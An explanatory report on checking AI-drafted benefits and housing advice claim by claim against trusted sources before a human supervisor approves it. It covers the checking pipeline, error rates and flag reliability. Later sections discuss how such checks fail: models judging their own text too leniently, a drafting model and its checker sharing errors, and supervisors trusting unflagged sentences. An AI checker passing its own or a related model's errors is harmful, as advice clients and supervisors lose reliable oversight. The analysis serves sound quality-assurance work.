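# Checking AI answers claim by claim against trusted sources in public-sector advice

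## Public-sector advice, AI drafts and the people who check them

Public-sector advice is help with the rules that decide what people can claim, what they owe and where they can live. People ask whether they qualify for Universal Credit (the main British benefit for people with little or no income), whether an eviction notice is valid, how to deal with a tax demand or a debt, or what an immigration application needs. Government departments and local councils answer some of these questions, and charities answer many of the others for free. Citizens Advice, a charity with 270 local organisations across England and Wales, advised 2.8 million people in 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. One person often has several connected problems. In *Building a National Advice Workforce Strategy* (2026), AdviceUK, the membership body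 for independent advice centres, gives the example of a single case that combines a benefit decision, rent arrears and a health problem that makes the others worse.

A wrong answer can easily cost the client money, as the rules on overpaid benefits show. If the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays someone too much Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, purely through its own mistake, the claimant can normally keep the money. But Shaw (2026), in *Dealing with UC overpayments*, a paper for welfare rights advisers, explains that the department can always recover an overpayment of Universal Credit if it has calculated the sum correctly. DWP's staff guide, *Overpayments*, applies this even where official error alone caused the overpayment. *Overpayments under the Universal Credit system*, a guide from the charity Turn2us, describes a woman who has to repay because her employer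 misreported her income, although she was not at fault. An adviser who applies the disability benefit rule to a Universal Credit client encourages that client to spend money that the department will want back. The department can deduct up to £63.74 a month from a single person aged 25 or over. The client may ask it to waive the debt, but Shaw notes that its policy reserves waivers for exceptional circumstances.

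A wrong answer can also put a client's right to challenge a decision at risk. A person who disagrees with a benefit decision usually has one month to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", the review that most DWP decisions must go through before an appeal. Age UK's *How to challenge a benefits decision through mandatory reconsideration* says that the department may accept a late request for up to 13 months if there is a good reason, such as illness or bereavement. A client who is told that they can challenge a decision, but isn't told the deadline, may miss it and have to argue for an exception.

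In a national poll for AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 35% of UK adults said they had used an AI tool for help with a problem such as one involving money, housing, benefits or the law. Citizens Advice's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* reports that some clients have been harmed by acting on bad advice from language models. Some advice services are more cautious and have the AI system write for the adviser, with an experienced colleague reading the text before the adviser uses it.

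### How an AI system drafts an answer, and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. On its own, it answers a question about housing law from what it learned in training, which may be out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the model answers. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) describes how the software uses the question to search for relevant documents, then gives the model both the question and the documents before it writes its answer. An advice service can limit the search to its trusted sources, a set of pages, manuals or laws that it has chosen in advance.

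This process limits the search to trusted sources, but the model still writes its own sentences, and nothing forces each one to match a passage in those sources. People often describe the process as restricting the model to trusted sources, which makes it sound stricter than it is.

A model can make three kinds of error when it drafts advice, for example on the one-month rule. It can misread the source, such as by taking the passage on late requests to mean that clients have 13 months to challenge a decision. It can add something the source does not contain, such as a claim that a letter stands a better chance than a phone call. Or it can leave out a condition, such as by urging the client to challenge the decision without warning that the new decision may reduce or stop the benefit. *HalluGuard* (2025), a project to train small models that detect such errors, separates claims that contradict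 the source from claims that nobody can verify from it. Omissions fit neither group, because the answer contains no sentence to compare with the source.

Errors often start before the model writes anything. *SoK* (2026), a review of RAG systems, lists passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact, documents that conflict, and material that the model overlooks because it is in the middle of a long input. *CIVI* (2026), a test of ten models on questions about government information in three countries, traced 72.1% of failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in what the models had learned. Those models ran their own searches, so the share could be quite different for a service with a small, well-kept set of pages.

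In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) put 317 legal questions, on European data protection law and on a national civil code, to eight RAG systems. They split the answers into claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or did not support. For the best system, these bad claims averaged 1.5% of claims on data protection and 1.2% on the civil code, but 20.1% of its data protection answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers contained at least one. Its data protection answers contained about 18 claims each, and half of the flawed ones had just one bad claim, so someone checking such answers is mostly looking for one error among many good claims. The test involved no advisers or supervisors. The exact rates will also date, as newer models have since overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5, the model behind that system.

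### From client to supervisor and back

That reader is the supervisor. The job is clearest in Caddy, an AI assistant that Citizens Advice staff in Greater Manchester built for their advisers. A client brings a problem to an adviser, who may be a trainee. The adviser types a question into Caddy, which searches its trusted sources and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor, who is an experienced colleague, then approves, edits or rejects the draft. *Introducing Caddy*, the tool's own guide, explains that advisers see only what a supervisor has approved, or the supervisor's comments on a rejected draft. The adviser then gives the client the answer in words that suit the conversation.

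SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) records a public session at which someone asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step. Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice replied that the supervisor was a crucial safeguard against AI errors. The supervisor also has a regulatory role in immigration advice, which the organisation gives under an official accreditation. The accreditation covers an AI draft only if the supervisor approves it.

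Supervisors have little time to check each draft. *Caddy*, a UK government page on the project, puts the whole cycle of drafting, validating and returning an answer at about four minutes. In part of that time, supervisors have to decide whether each rule in the draft is right and current, whether it fits a client they know only through the adviser's question, and whether a deadline or an exception is missing. They may also have to rewrite the text. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on AI in American benefits agencies, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that human oversight works only if the overseers have the time and support to overturn what the system produces. They cite research in which people struggled to judge the accuracy of algorithmic advice even after training. They also concede that existing studies do not show which form of oversight suits benefits work.

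More supervisors would help, but they are hard to find. Stanford Law School says that even before the AI system arrived at Citizens Advice, cases were growing more complex, trainees needed more guidance, and there were too few experienced people to give it. The wider sector also has trouble keeping staff. In AdviceUK's *Staff shortages undermine access to life-saving free, independent advice* (2025), 88% of organisations reported major difficulties with recruitment and retention, and the average service had lost three staff or volunteers in a year and needed three more advisers to meet demand. AdviceUK says that experienced advisers are leaving for better-paid work. Services cannot easily replace their knowledge, since much of it comes from years of practice. Legal Futures' *Advice agencies call for national strategies to tackle “workforce crisis”* reports a survey in which only 27% of advisers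 held an advice qualification. AdviceUK campaigns for more funding, and its figures cover advisers and other staff rather than supervisors specifically, but services would draw their future supervisors from today's advisers.

### Supported, true, applicable, complete

A claim-by-claim checker is meant to save some of the supervisor's time. A claim is one statement from a draft answer that can be true or false by itself. How the checker can help depends on which of four easily confused questions the supervisor is asking. The housing examples below rest on a recent change in the law. The UK government's *Get on top of the renting changes* explains that private landlords in England lost the power to evict tenants without giving a reason, known as "Section 21" eviction, on 1 May 2026.

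- Does the source support the claim? "Your landlord can evict you without giving a reason" matches a housing page from 2025.
- Is the claim true? The same sentence has been false for private tenants in England since 1 May 2026.
- Does it apply to this client? "Section 21 evictions have ended" is true of private renting, but this client rents from a housing association, which the change will not reach until 2027.
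- Is the whole answer complete? "You can ask the department to look at its decision again" is correct, but the client also needs to know about the one-month limit.

A checker tests whether the trusted sources support a claim, and how far that also shows the claim is true depends on the sources. If they are correct and current, a supported claim will usually be true, but an outdated page left in the set can lead the checker to approve a sentence that would mislead the client. A draft may also contain a correct rule that the model learned in training but the sources do not cover, and the checker will then find no support for a true claim.

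Whether a rule applies depends on facts about the client, which the adviser's question may not contain. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), a collection of 22,066 questions built from GOV.UK text, defines its subject as questions about the asker's own circumstances. GOV.UK Chat, the government's assistant for the public, avoids this difficulty, as *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives requests for advice as an example of what it cannot fulfil. Advisers cannot avoid such requests. Their clients may also misunderstand the law, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the most likely bad outcome for people without a lawyer is that a model accepts the mistaken premise and builds on it. This is a judgement the paper did not measure, but it fits a result from Das and colleagues, whose systems made many errors on expert-written questions that contained a false assumption. Checking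 each claim can miss this kind of error, because an answer built on a wrong premise can consist entirely of supported claims.

### Links, scores and verdicts

There are two simpler alternatives to claim-by-claim checking, and an example shows how they differ. Suppose the DWP has overpaid a client's Universal Credit through its own mistake. The draft answer contains three claims: the client does not have to repay the money, the client can ask for a waiver, and the department's current policy limits deductions to 15% of the standard allowance. Only the last two are correct.

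The most common aid is a list of links under the answer. The draft would link to the right page on overpayments but still contain the error. The supervisor would have to open the page, find the passage and compare it with each sentence, and with 18 claims and several pages that could take longer than the whole four minutes. An advantage of links is that they involve no judgement that could itself be wrong. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that users appreciated being able to check answers at source, although those users were members of the public with one question each, not supervisors with a queue.

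The other aid is a single score for the whole answer, such as the share of its claims that the sources support. The example would score 67%, low enough to prompt a closer look. But a draft with one false claim among 18 would score 94%, and that claim might be the one about repayment. The supervisor cannot tell from the score which sentence to distrust. A score is more useful for routing (deciding which drafts go to a human at all), because that decision concerns the whole draft.

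A claim-by-claim checker splits the draft into claims, looks up each one in the trusted sources and gives it a verdict: supported, contradicted or not enough information. The supervisor sees a visible warning, or flag, on any claim whose verdict is not "supported". In the example, the checker would flag the claim about repayment and ideally show the passage that contradicts it beside the flag. Flags give the supervisor a place to start reading, but the checker also adds a new source of error because it can flag a correct claim or pass a wrong one.

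### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether this trade-off is worthwhile is incomplete and comes from several kinds of work. Statistical reasoning can show how far a flag should change a supervisor's mind, but only once someone has measured how often the drafts and the checker are wrong. Benchmark tests provide such measurements for each step of the checking, mostly using material from outside advice work and without a supervisor. Experiments with human checkers show whether people catch more errors with this kind of help, but these too are mostly outside advice work. Trials with caseworkers, as American studies call advisers, involve people who know the rules and the clients, but the AI help they receive is not claim checking. Live services can count the drafts their supervisors approve, but that count includes any wrong drafts the supervisors missed.

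None of these can replace the others. A checker could score well on every benchmark and still make advice worse if supervisors with a queue of drafts stopped reading the sentences it didn't flag.

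## How an answer is split into claims and checked, step by step

Suppose an adviser asks whether a client can get Universal Credit. The client has £17,500 from selling her home two months ago, and she wants to buy another home with it. An AI system writes this draft answer:

> Universal Credit has a savings limit of £16,000. Savings under £6,000 do not count, and savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce the payment by £4.35 a month for each £500. Decisions usually come within two weeks. With £17,500, she cannot get it. It would be a good idea to go through her other options with her.

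The draft makes five claims, one of which contains a planted error. It says the payment falls by £4.35 for each £500, but the correct figure is £250, as stated in GOV.UK's guidance page on savings, *Universal Credit*, and in the law, *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013, Section 72* (2013). The £16,000 and £6,000 figures are right. Regulation 18, *Capital limit*, sets the upper limit, and *ADM Chapter H1*, the DWP's guidance for its own decision-makers, repeats it. A minister's written answer of 6 November 2026, in UK Parliament's *Pensions* (2026), confirms that both thresholds still apply. The example is an illustration, not the output of a real system, and shows the verdicts a checker would give if every step worked.

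### From FActScore to the designs of 2026

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced the basic method in *FActScore* (2023), to measure how accurate a language model's longer texts are. The claims are short statements with one piece of information each, and the score of a text is a simple fraction:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, sets out three assumptions behind this fraction: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Equal weight suits benefits advice badly because, in the example, a wrong claim about how long decisions take would lower the score as much as a wrong claim about whether the client can get the benefit. The fraction also doesn't account for what a text leaves out, so a model can score higher by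 writing less.

Later systems kept the same basic steps but changed the details. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, describe how FActScore checked claims only against Wikipedia and gave only two verdicts, supported or not supported. In 2024, Wei and colleagues built SAFE, which extended the search to Google, and Song and colleagues built VeriScore, which skips statements that can't be checked and has a third verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The third verdict is useful to a supervisor because it separates the £500, which the sources contradict, from the two weeks, which they don't mention. The supervisor can correct the £500 immediately but has to look up the two-week figure or delete it.

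Saeed and Razniewski built a checker for encyclopedia articles written by AI. It searches Wikipedia and 133 chosen websites instead of the open web, so it is closer than the others to an advice service with a fixed set of trusted sources. Microsoft's *Claimify*, from 2025, focuses on splitting text into claims, which earlier systems mostly did with a single simple instruction. The 2026 designs make the splitting more efficient, replace the large model used for verdicts with a small one, or trace where in the process a checker goes wrong. The developers tested all these systems on material outside advice work, such as biographies, news summaries and claims about Wikipedia topics.

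Put together, these systems give a procedure of nine steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select | The question and the draft, sentence by sentence | The sentences that contain something checkable | General language model |
| 2. Split | A selected sentence | A list of claims | General language model, or a smaller one trained for the job |
| 3. Rewrite | A claim, the question and the nearby sentences | A claim that makes sense alone | Usually the same model as for splitting |
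| 4. Retrieve | A claim | A few dozen candidate passages from the trusted sources | Keyword index and embedding model |
| 5. Rerank | The claim and the candidates | The best few passages | Small model that scores one claim and one passage at a time |
| 6. Judge | The claim and its passages | A verdict and the passage behind it | Large general model or small dedicated one |
| 7. Validate | The judge's reply | The same verdict, or "not enough information" | Mostly fixed rules in ordinary code |
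| 8. Combine | All the verdicts | A score or decision for the whole draft | None, only arithmetic |
| 9. Display | Claims, passages and verdicts | Flags on the draft | None |

### Turning the draft into claims

Claimify first splits the answer into sentences and attaches context to each, such as the neighbouring sentences and the heading above. A language model then discards the sentences that contain nothing checkable and trims those that mix fact with opinion. In the example, it would discard the last sentence, because a suggestion to go through the client's options cannot be true or false.

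The other four sentences yield five claims, because the second sentence contains two rules. A cut in the wrong place can change what a sentence means. Microsoft gives the example of a sentence saying that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries have failed to meet their obligations. If the splitter drops the condition, the claim becomes that the organisation has supported trade barriers, which a checker would probably call false. Benefit rules are full of such conditions. Without "between the two", the third claim would be that every £500 of savings reduces the payment, which is wrong for someone with £3,000 whatever the rate.

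Each claim also has to make sense by itself, because the later steps handle it separately from the rest of the draft. "Between the two" has to become "between £6,000 and £16,000", and "she cannot get it" has to name the person and the benefit. Claimify fills such gaps from the question or the rest of the answer before it splits the sentence. If the context still allows two readings, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. Skipping these sentences may partly explain why 99% of its claims follow from the sentence they came from. But a skipped sentence gets no verdict, and it will look the same as one that passed unless the display marks it as unchecked.

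After selection, splitting and rewriting, the checker has this list:

1. The savings limit for Universal Credit is £16,000.
2. Savings under £6,000 do not affect a Universal Credit payment.
3. Between £6,000 and £16,000, savings reduce a Universal Credit payment by £4.35 a month for each £500.
4. Decisions on Universal Credit claims usually come within two weeks.
5. A person with £17,500 in savings cannot get Universal Credit.

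The fifth claim is clear without the house sale, so a model that adds only the context needed to understand a claim would leave the sale out.

Claimify makes separate calls to a language model for selecting, rewriting and splitting. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does all three in one call per sentence. The model receives the question, the target sentence and two sentences on either side. It first picks out the checkable part and rewrites it to stand alone. Then it notes any relationship that the split must preserve, such as a cause, a comparison or who made a statement, before writing the claims. The model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After it was trained on examples from a model with 405 billion, its claims led to verdicts about as accurate as those based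 on the larger model's claims.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, proposes three tests for a good split. The claims should together cover everything in the original text, each one should follow from that text, and they should not repeat each other. The tests need to be used together, because a splitter that returned the whole sentence unchanged would pass the first two without splitting anything. A claim can also be true without following from the text. A capable model may well replace the draft's £500 with the correct Universal Credit figure, £250, when it copies out the third claim. The checker would then find support for the claim, and the error would stay in the draft without a flag. Huang describes the same danger with a wrong date of birth in a biography.

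The number of claims largely determines how much work the later steps take, because each claim needs its own search and verdict. Magomere and colleagues compared ways of splitting texts and found that FActScore's method produced an average of about 23 claims per text, while their own produced about 8. Some of the extra claims were useless, such as the claim that a certain date is a date. A third method, which decides whether to split each text at all, averaged fewer than two claims per text, and an error can go unnoticed among the correct statements in such broad claims.

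### Finding the passages

The checker then searches the trusted sources for passages relevant to each claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup that runs two different searches and merges the results.

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, adjusting for the length of the passage. It works well for exact figures, so "£4.35" in the third claim finds passages with that amount. It is weaker when the source uses different words from the claim. Regulation 72, for example, treats a person's "capital" as "yielding a monthly income" and doesn't mention savings or a falling payment. Embedding search works better in these cases. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (768 in this system), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then ranks passages by how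 close their lists are to the claim's.

The two searches score passages on different scales, so the checker can't simply add the scores up. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two rankings. For a passage d, the fused score is

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + r(d))

where r(d) is the passage's position in a ranking, counted from zero, and the sum runs over the rankings in which it appears. Suppose the GOV.UK passage with the £250 rate comes first in the keyword search and third in the embedding search. It scores 1/60 + 1/62, or about 0.033. A passage that comes first in one ranking and is missing from the other scores only 1/60, or about 0.017. Even a passage in twentieth place in both would beat that, with 2/79, or about 0.025. The formula therefore favours passages that both searches find over passages that only one of them ranks highly.

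Each search in this system returns up to 40 candidate passages, which a reranker then sorts by relevance. Embedding search compares two lists of numbers, one computed from the claim and one from the passage. The reranker instead processes the claim and passage together and gives the pair one relevance score. This is more precise but slower, so the reranker runs only on the passages the search returned. The judge then receives at most eight passages, of up to 2,400 characters each and 16,000 characters in total.

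The third claim shows why the order matters. *ADM Chapter H1* gives the example of a claimant called Pearl, whose savings of £6,105 count as £4.35 of monthly income. The example covers the right rule and includes the right amount, but it can't settle the claim because Pearl is £105 over the threshold, which counts as one step of £4.35 whether the steps are £250 or £500 wide. In the GOV.UK page's example, Sam has £6,300 and loses £8.70, or two steps. The draft's version of the rule would deduct only one step, so this example does settle the claim. If the judge received the passage about Pearl but not the one about Sam, the best possible verdict would be "not enough information".

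Some systems search again when the first passages look inadequate. Pavlíček and colleagues tested four ways of doing this. The simplest prompts the model to check whether the evidence is sufficient and what is missing, and the most elaborate is an agent that chooses its own searches. The four methods needed about two to ten model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search, and none was consistently more accurate than the single search. The model was fairly small, with 9 billion parameters, so a stronger one might make better use of the extra searches.

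### Judging a claim and validating the verdict

The judge is the model that compares a claim with its passages. In the system of Pavlíček and colleagues, it outputs whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and with what confidence. Along with a verdict on the claim, it returns the passages it relied on, how much of the claim they cover, and the reasons for the verdict. Besides the usual three verdicts, it can return "conflicting evidence", which would be useful if the trusted sources included both an outdated page and its replacement.

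The fourth claim in the example is the hardest to judge. The search finds nothing on how long decisions take. The closest match is a passage in GOV.UK's *Manage your Universal Credit claim after you apply* stating that the first payment usually comes five weeks after the claim. The department could decide after two weeks and pay after five, so the passage does not contradict the fourth claim, though a hasty judge might think it does. The right verdict is "not enough information".

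| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The limit is £16,000 | Claimants must usually have no more than £16,000 | Supported |
| 2. Savings under £6,000 do not count | Savings below £6,000 do not affect the award | Supported |
| 3. £4.35 a month for each £500 | The reduction is £4.35 for every £250 between £6,000 and £16,000 | Contradicted |
| 4. Decisions usually come within two weeks | Nothing on decisions; the first payment usually comes after five weeks | Not enough information |
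| 5. A person with £17,500 cannot get it | "Helen has savings of £17,000. She is not eligible for Universal Credit." | Supported |

A judge's verdict can contradict its own reasoning, so Pavlíček and colleagues add a validation step. In their example, the false claim was that Labor Day, the American public holiday, cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The search found the right sentence. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was wrong, but its verdict was "supported".

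The program checks each verdict against four rules and replaces any that breaks one with "not enough information". A verdict of "supported" or "contradicted" needs at least one passage that the judge rated as supporting or contradicting the claim, respectively, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts. If some passages support the claim and others contradict it, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence". If the claim is about what somebody said or announced, a second model call checks that the passages establish who said it and when.

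In the Labor Day case, the rules replaced a wrong verdict with a safer one that was still not right. They can also overturn correct verdicts, and on one of the three sets of test claims they did so often enough to lower accuracy by six percentage points. A verdict of "not enough information" can therefore have at least three causes: the sources may not cover the claim, the judge may have missed evidence it was given, or a rule may have overridden a definite verdict. Displaying the cause would help a supervisor decide whether to look further. A supervisor who knows that the judge originally called a claim false will probably check it more closely than a claim on which the search found nothing.

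### Small judges and large ones

The judge can be a large general model like the one that wrote the draft, or a much smaller one that only compares texts. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that uses a small judge. A general model with 7 to 9 billion parameters first extracts the claims. It is told to copy them word for word, which guards against it silently correcting £500 to £250. A judge with only 435 million parameters then checks each claim against a passage. It is trained solely to estimate the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

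HallDetect has no search step. It divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which makes 31 pieces of different sizes, and compares each claim with all of them. Some evidence sits in a single sentence and some is spread over a page, so the different sizes raise the chance that one piece will show it clearly. The score of a claim is

score(claim) = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

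The two probabilities may come from different pieces. To use invented figures, the third claim's best support might be 0.05 and its strongest contradiction 0.95, for a score of −0.90. The fourth claim might have 0.04 and 0.03, for a score of 0.01, meaning it is unsupported but not contradicted. This design suits a single document, but an advice service with thousands of pages would still have to search for the right page first.

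Oukelmoun and colleagues tested whether HallDetect could tell faithful texts from unfaithful ones, using news summaries, dialogue summaries, deliberately altered summaries and answers to biomedical questions. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system catches most of the bad texts and raises few false alarms. On the news summaries, HallDetect scored between 0.73 and 0.77, depending on which model extracted the claims. The same small judge scored 0.64 when it compared the whole summary with the whole article, and it missed almost half of the bad summaries. That fits the idea that one error is easy to miss among many correct statements. However, HallDetect split the summary into claims and also divided the article into pieces, so the test can't show which change helped.

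HallDetect raises many false alarms. On the news summaries, it caught at least 96% of the bad ones, but around four in ten of those it flagged were fine. On the dialogue summaries, more than three quarters of its flags were wrong. On the biomedical answers, a crude measure of how similar the answer was to the source did better than HallDetect with one of the three extracting models, but not with the other two.

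General models did worse than HallDetect on the news summaries, scoring from 0.32 to 0.59. But these were 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which the researchers had compressed to run on a home computer's graphics card. The result is therefore little guide to how the large models of late 2026 would perform, and Oukelmoun and colleagues do not claim to beat full-size systems. The stronger arguments for a small judge are practical. It needs less than a gigabyte of graphics memory, so a charity could run it on its own machine and keep clients' details in the building. A general model can explain its verdict in words, and it may cope better with rules that have several conditions. Some researchers choose a model between these two. Magomere and colleagues use a judge with 7 billion parameters trained specifically to check facts, while Saeed and Razniewski pay for a small commercial model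 because their checking costs are low anyway.

A draft answer might contain 18 claims, about the average in the legal answers that Das and colleagues examined. To check it, Pavlíček and colleagues' single-search method would need around 18 to 20 calls to a general model for the verdicts, plus those for splitting the answer into claims. With their search agent, the number would rise to roughly 80 to 130. HallDetect would call a general model once, to extract the claims, and its small judge would make up to 558 comparisons, each needing far less computation than a call in which a model writes text.

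The time these checks take is less clear. Pavlíček and colleagues measure the work in calls, and Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure running times. Once the checker has separated the claims, they don't depend on each other, so a service could check all 18 at the same time and the supervisor might wait little longer than for one. The service would have to time this on its own equipment, since even one extra minute would lengthen the four-minute cycle at Citizens Advice by a quarter.

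### Citing while writing

A simpler option is to have the model cite a source for each sentence as it writes the draft. This needs no second search or judge, and the supervisor gets a link beside each sentence instead of a list at the end. But a model that misread £250 as £500 would still link to the correct GOV.UK page, so the supervisor has to open the page to find the error, as with a list.

Checking an answer after it is written is more independent, though how much more depends on the design. Saeed and Razniewski search for evidence using only an article's subject, so the article's wording can't influence which passages the search returns. Most checkers search with the claim itself, so a wrong claim may bring up passages that happen to resemble it. Oukelmoun and colleagues cite research in which language models were too lenient with text that resembled their own, which is a reason not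 to have the model that wrote the draft also judge it.

A service could use both methods. The model would cite as it wrote, and the checker would add the cited passage to the candidates from its own search. The judge would then have the passage the model cited as well as any that contradict it. A citation that doesn't support its sentence would also be worth flagging, because it suggests that the model misread the source or wrote from memory.

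### Combining the verdicts and showing them

The draft's overall result depends on how the five verdicts are combined. FActScore is the fraction of claims that are supported, here three out of five, or 60%. Saeed and Razniewski also calculate a version that leaves out claims the evidence doesn't settle, which here would be three out of four, or 75%. Magomere and colleagues apply a stricter rule to single sentences, which pass only if every claim in them does, so the sentence with the £500 fails even though half of it is right.

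The fractions also depend on how finely the splitter divides the draft. If it had extracted "Universal Credit has a savings limit" as a separate claim, FActScore's result would have risen to four out of six, or 67%, for the same draft.

HallDetect's formula works more like an alarm than an average:

result = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/n)

A higher result means a less trustworthy text, and the system flags anything above 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is set to 1, so the £500 claim alone would get the draft flagged. Suppose a supervisor corrected that figure and the claim then scored 0.95, like the three supported ones. The claim about two weeks, at 0.01, would still keep the result at 0.62. An ordinary average of the five scores, where 1 is the best possible, would be a reassuring 0.76. The stricter formula makes sense where a missed error does more harm than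 a false alarm, but if a service used it to choose which drafts supervisors see, they would probably see almost all of them.

The supervisor's screen would show the separate verdicts as two flags. It would display the GOV.UK passage with the £250 rate beside the £500, and the supervisor could correct the figure in seconds. It would also display a note beside the two weeks that the search found nothing on decision times. Oukelmoun and colleagues see an advantage in such a display because reviewers can concentrate on the flagged claims alone.

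The first, second and fifth claims would have no flag. The fifth, which answers the adviser's question, is marked "supported" on the evidence of Helen's £17,000, even though *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013, Amounts earmarked for special purposes* (2013) exempt money from the sale of a home for six months if the claimant means to buy another.

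## How much a flag or a clean result tells a supervisor

In the savings example, the supervisor sees two flags and three claims without one. How far to trust either depends partly on the checker, which can be wrong in two ways:

miss rate = wrong claims without a flag ÷ all wrong claims

false-alarm rate = correct claims with a flag ÷ all correct claims

When a flag appears, the supervisor wants to know how likely the flagged claim is to be wrong. That also depends on how many wrong claims the drafts contain. If e is the share of claims that are wrong, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

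share of flags that are right = e(1 − m) ÷ [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

The same formula applies to any detector of rare things. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) uses it for software that detects AI-made images. If 1% of images are AI-made, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, only about 48% of its flags are right.

"Wrong" here means false, not just unsupported. If a service has outdated pages, a test that counts only unsupported claims will therefore understate its miss rate.

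### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a service produces 100 drafts of 10 claims each, and 30 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. Its checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Correct claims | 48 | 922 | 970 |

Only 24 of the 72 flags are right, but they are still useful because 72 claims picked at random would contain about two errors. Before checking, a claim has a 3% chance of being wrong. A flag raises that chance to 33%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.6%.

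Supervisors approve whole drafts, and small false-alarm rates per claim add up. If errors and flags occur independently from claim to claim, a fully correct draft of ten claims has a 40% chance of at least one false flag when the false-alarm rate is 5% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and about a 10% chance when the rate is 1%. For an answer of 18 claims, like the legal answers that Das and colleagues examined, the chances are 60% and 17%.

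The same calculation works for a clean result. About 26 of the 100 drafts would contain an error, so a supervisor who approved everything unread would be wrong about a quarter of the time. About 47 drafts would have no flags, and about three of those (6%) would contain an error. That is much lower than 26%, but it may be too high for a service that wants to let unflagged drafts through unread.

Real errors are not fully independent. For example, if the sources don't cover a topic, one draft may get several false flags while most get none. In Das and colleagues' results, 1.5% of the best system's claims on data protection were bad. If those errors were independent, about 24% of 18-claim answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 20.1%, so independence was a fair approximation for those errors, but it may not hold for false flags.

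### Better drafts make flags less reliable

Language models are improving quickly, so a service may replace its drafting model but keep its checker. The next table shows how the same checker's results change as the drafts get better. The last column shows results for a checker with the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Same, with 1% false alarms |
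|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% | 90% |
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 48 | 33% | 71% |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 49 | 20% | 55% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 50 | 7% | 29% |

The number of true flags falls sharply, but the number of false flags hardly changes, because it depends on the number of correct claims, and almost all claims are correct in every row. In the last row, only about one flag in 13 would point to a real error, and a supervisor might reasonably stop reading them. For a third of the flags in that row to be right, the service would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8%.

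*HALLMARK* (2026) found this problem in tests of AI systems that look for false citations in research papers. If 2% of citations were false, only 4% of the flags from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, would be right. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the false citations, but they flagged so many good ones that less than 3% of their flags would be right. For a given share of false citations, the share of flags that are right depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 16 for the illustrative checker (80% to 5%), but GPT-5.1's result implies only about two.

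A service can usually lower the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold at which the checker flags a claim, but the checker will then miss more errors. The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false flag with the relevant passage beside it may take seconds to dismiss, while a missed error about repaying benefits may cost a client hundreds of pounds.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

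The example assumes that the checker misses 20% of wrong claims whichever model wrote them. But a rule that misleads the drafting model may also mislead the checker, especially if both are the same model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

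Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the drafting model accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 20%. With no correlation, both models accept the same 2% of false claims, so the checker misses a fifth of the drafting model's errors, as in the example. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same 5.6%, so the checker misses 56% of the drafting model's errors.

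In the 100 drafts, it would then miss about 17 of the 30 wrong claims instead of six. About one in six drafts without a flag would contain an error. The number of flags would fall from 72 to about 62, which the service could easily mistake for an improvement in the drafts.

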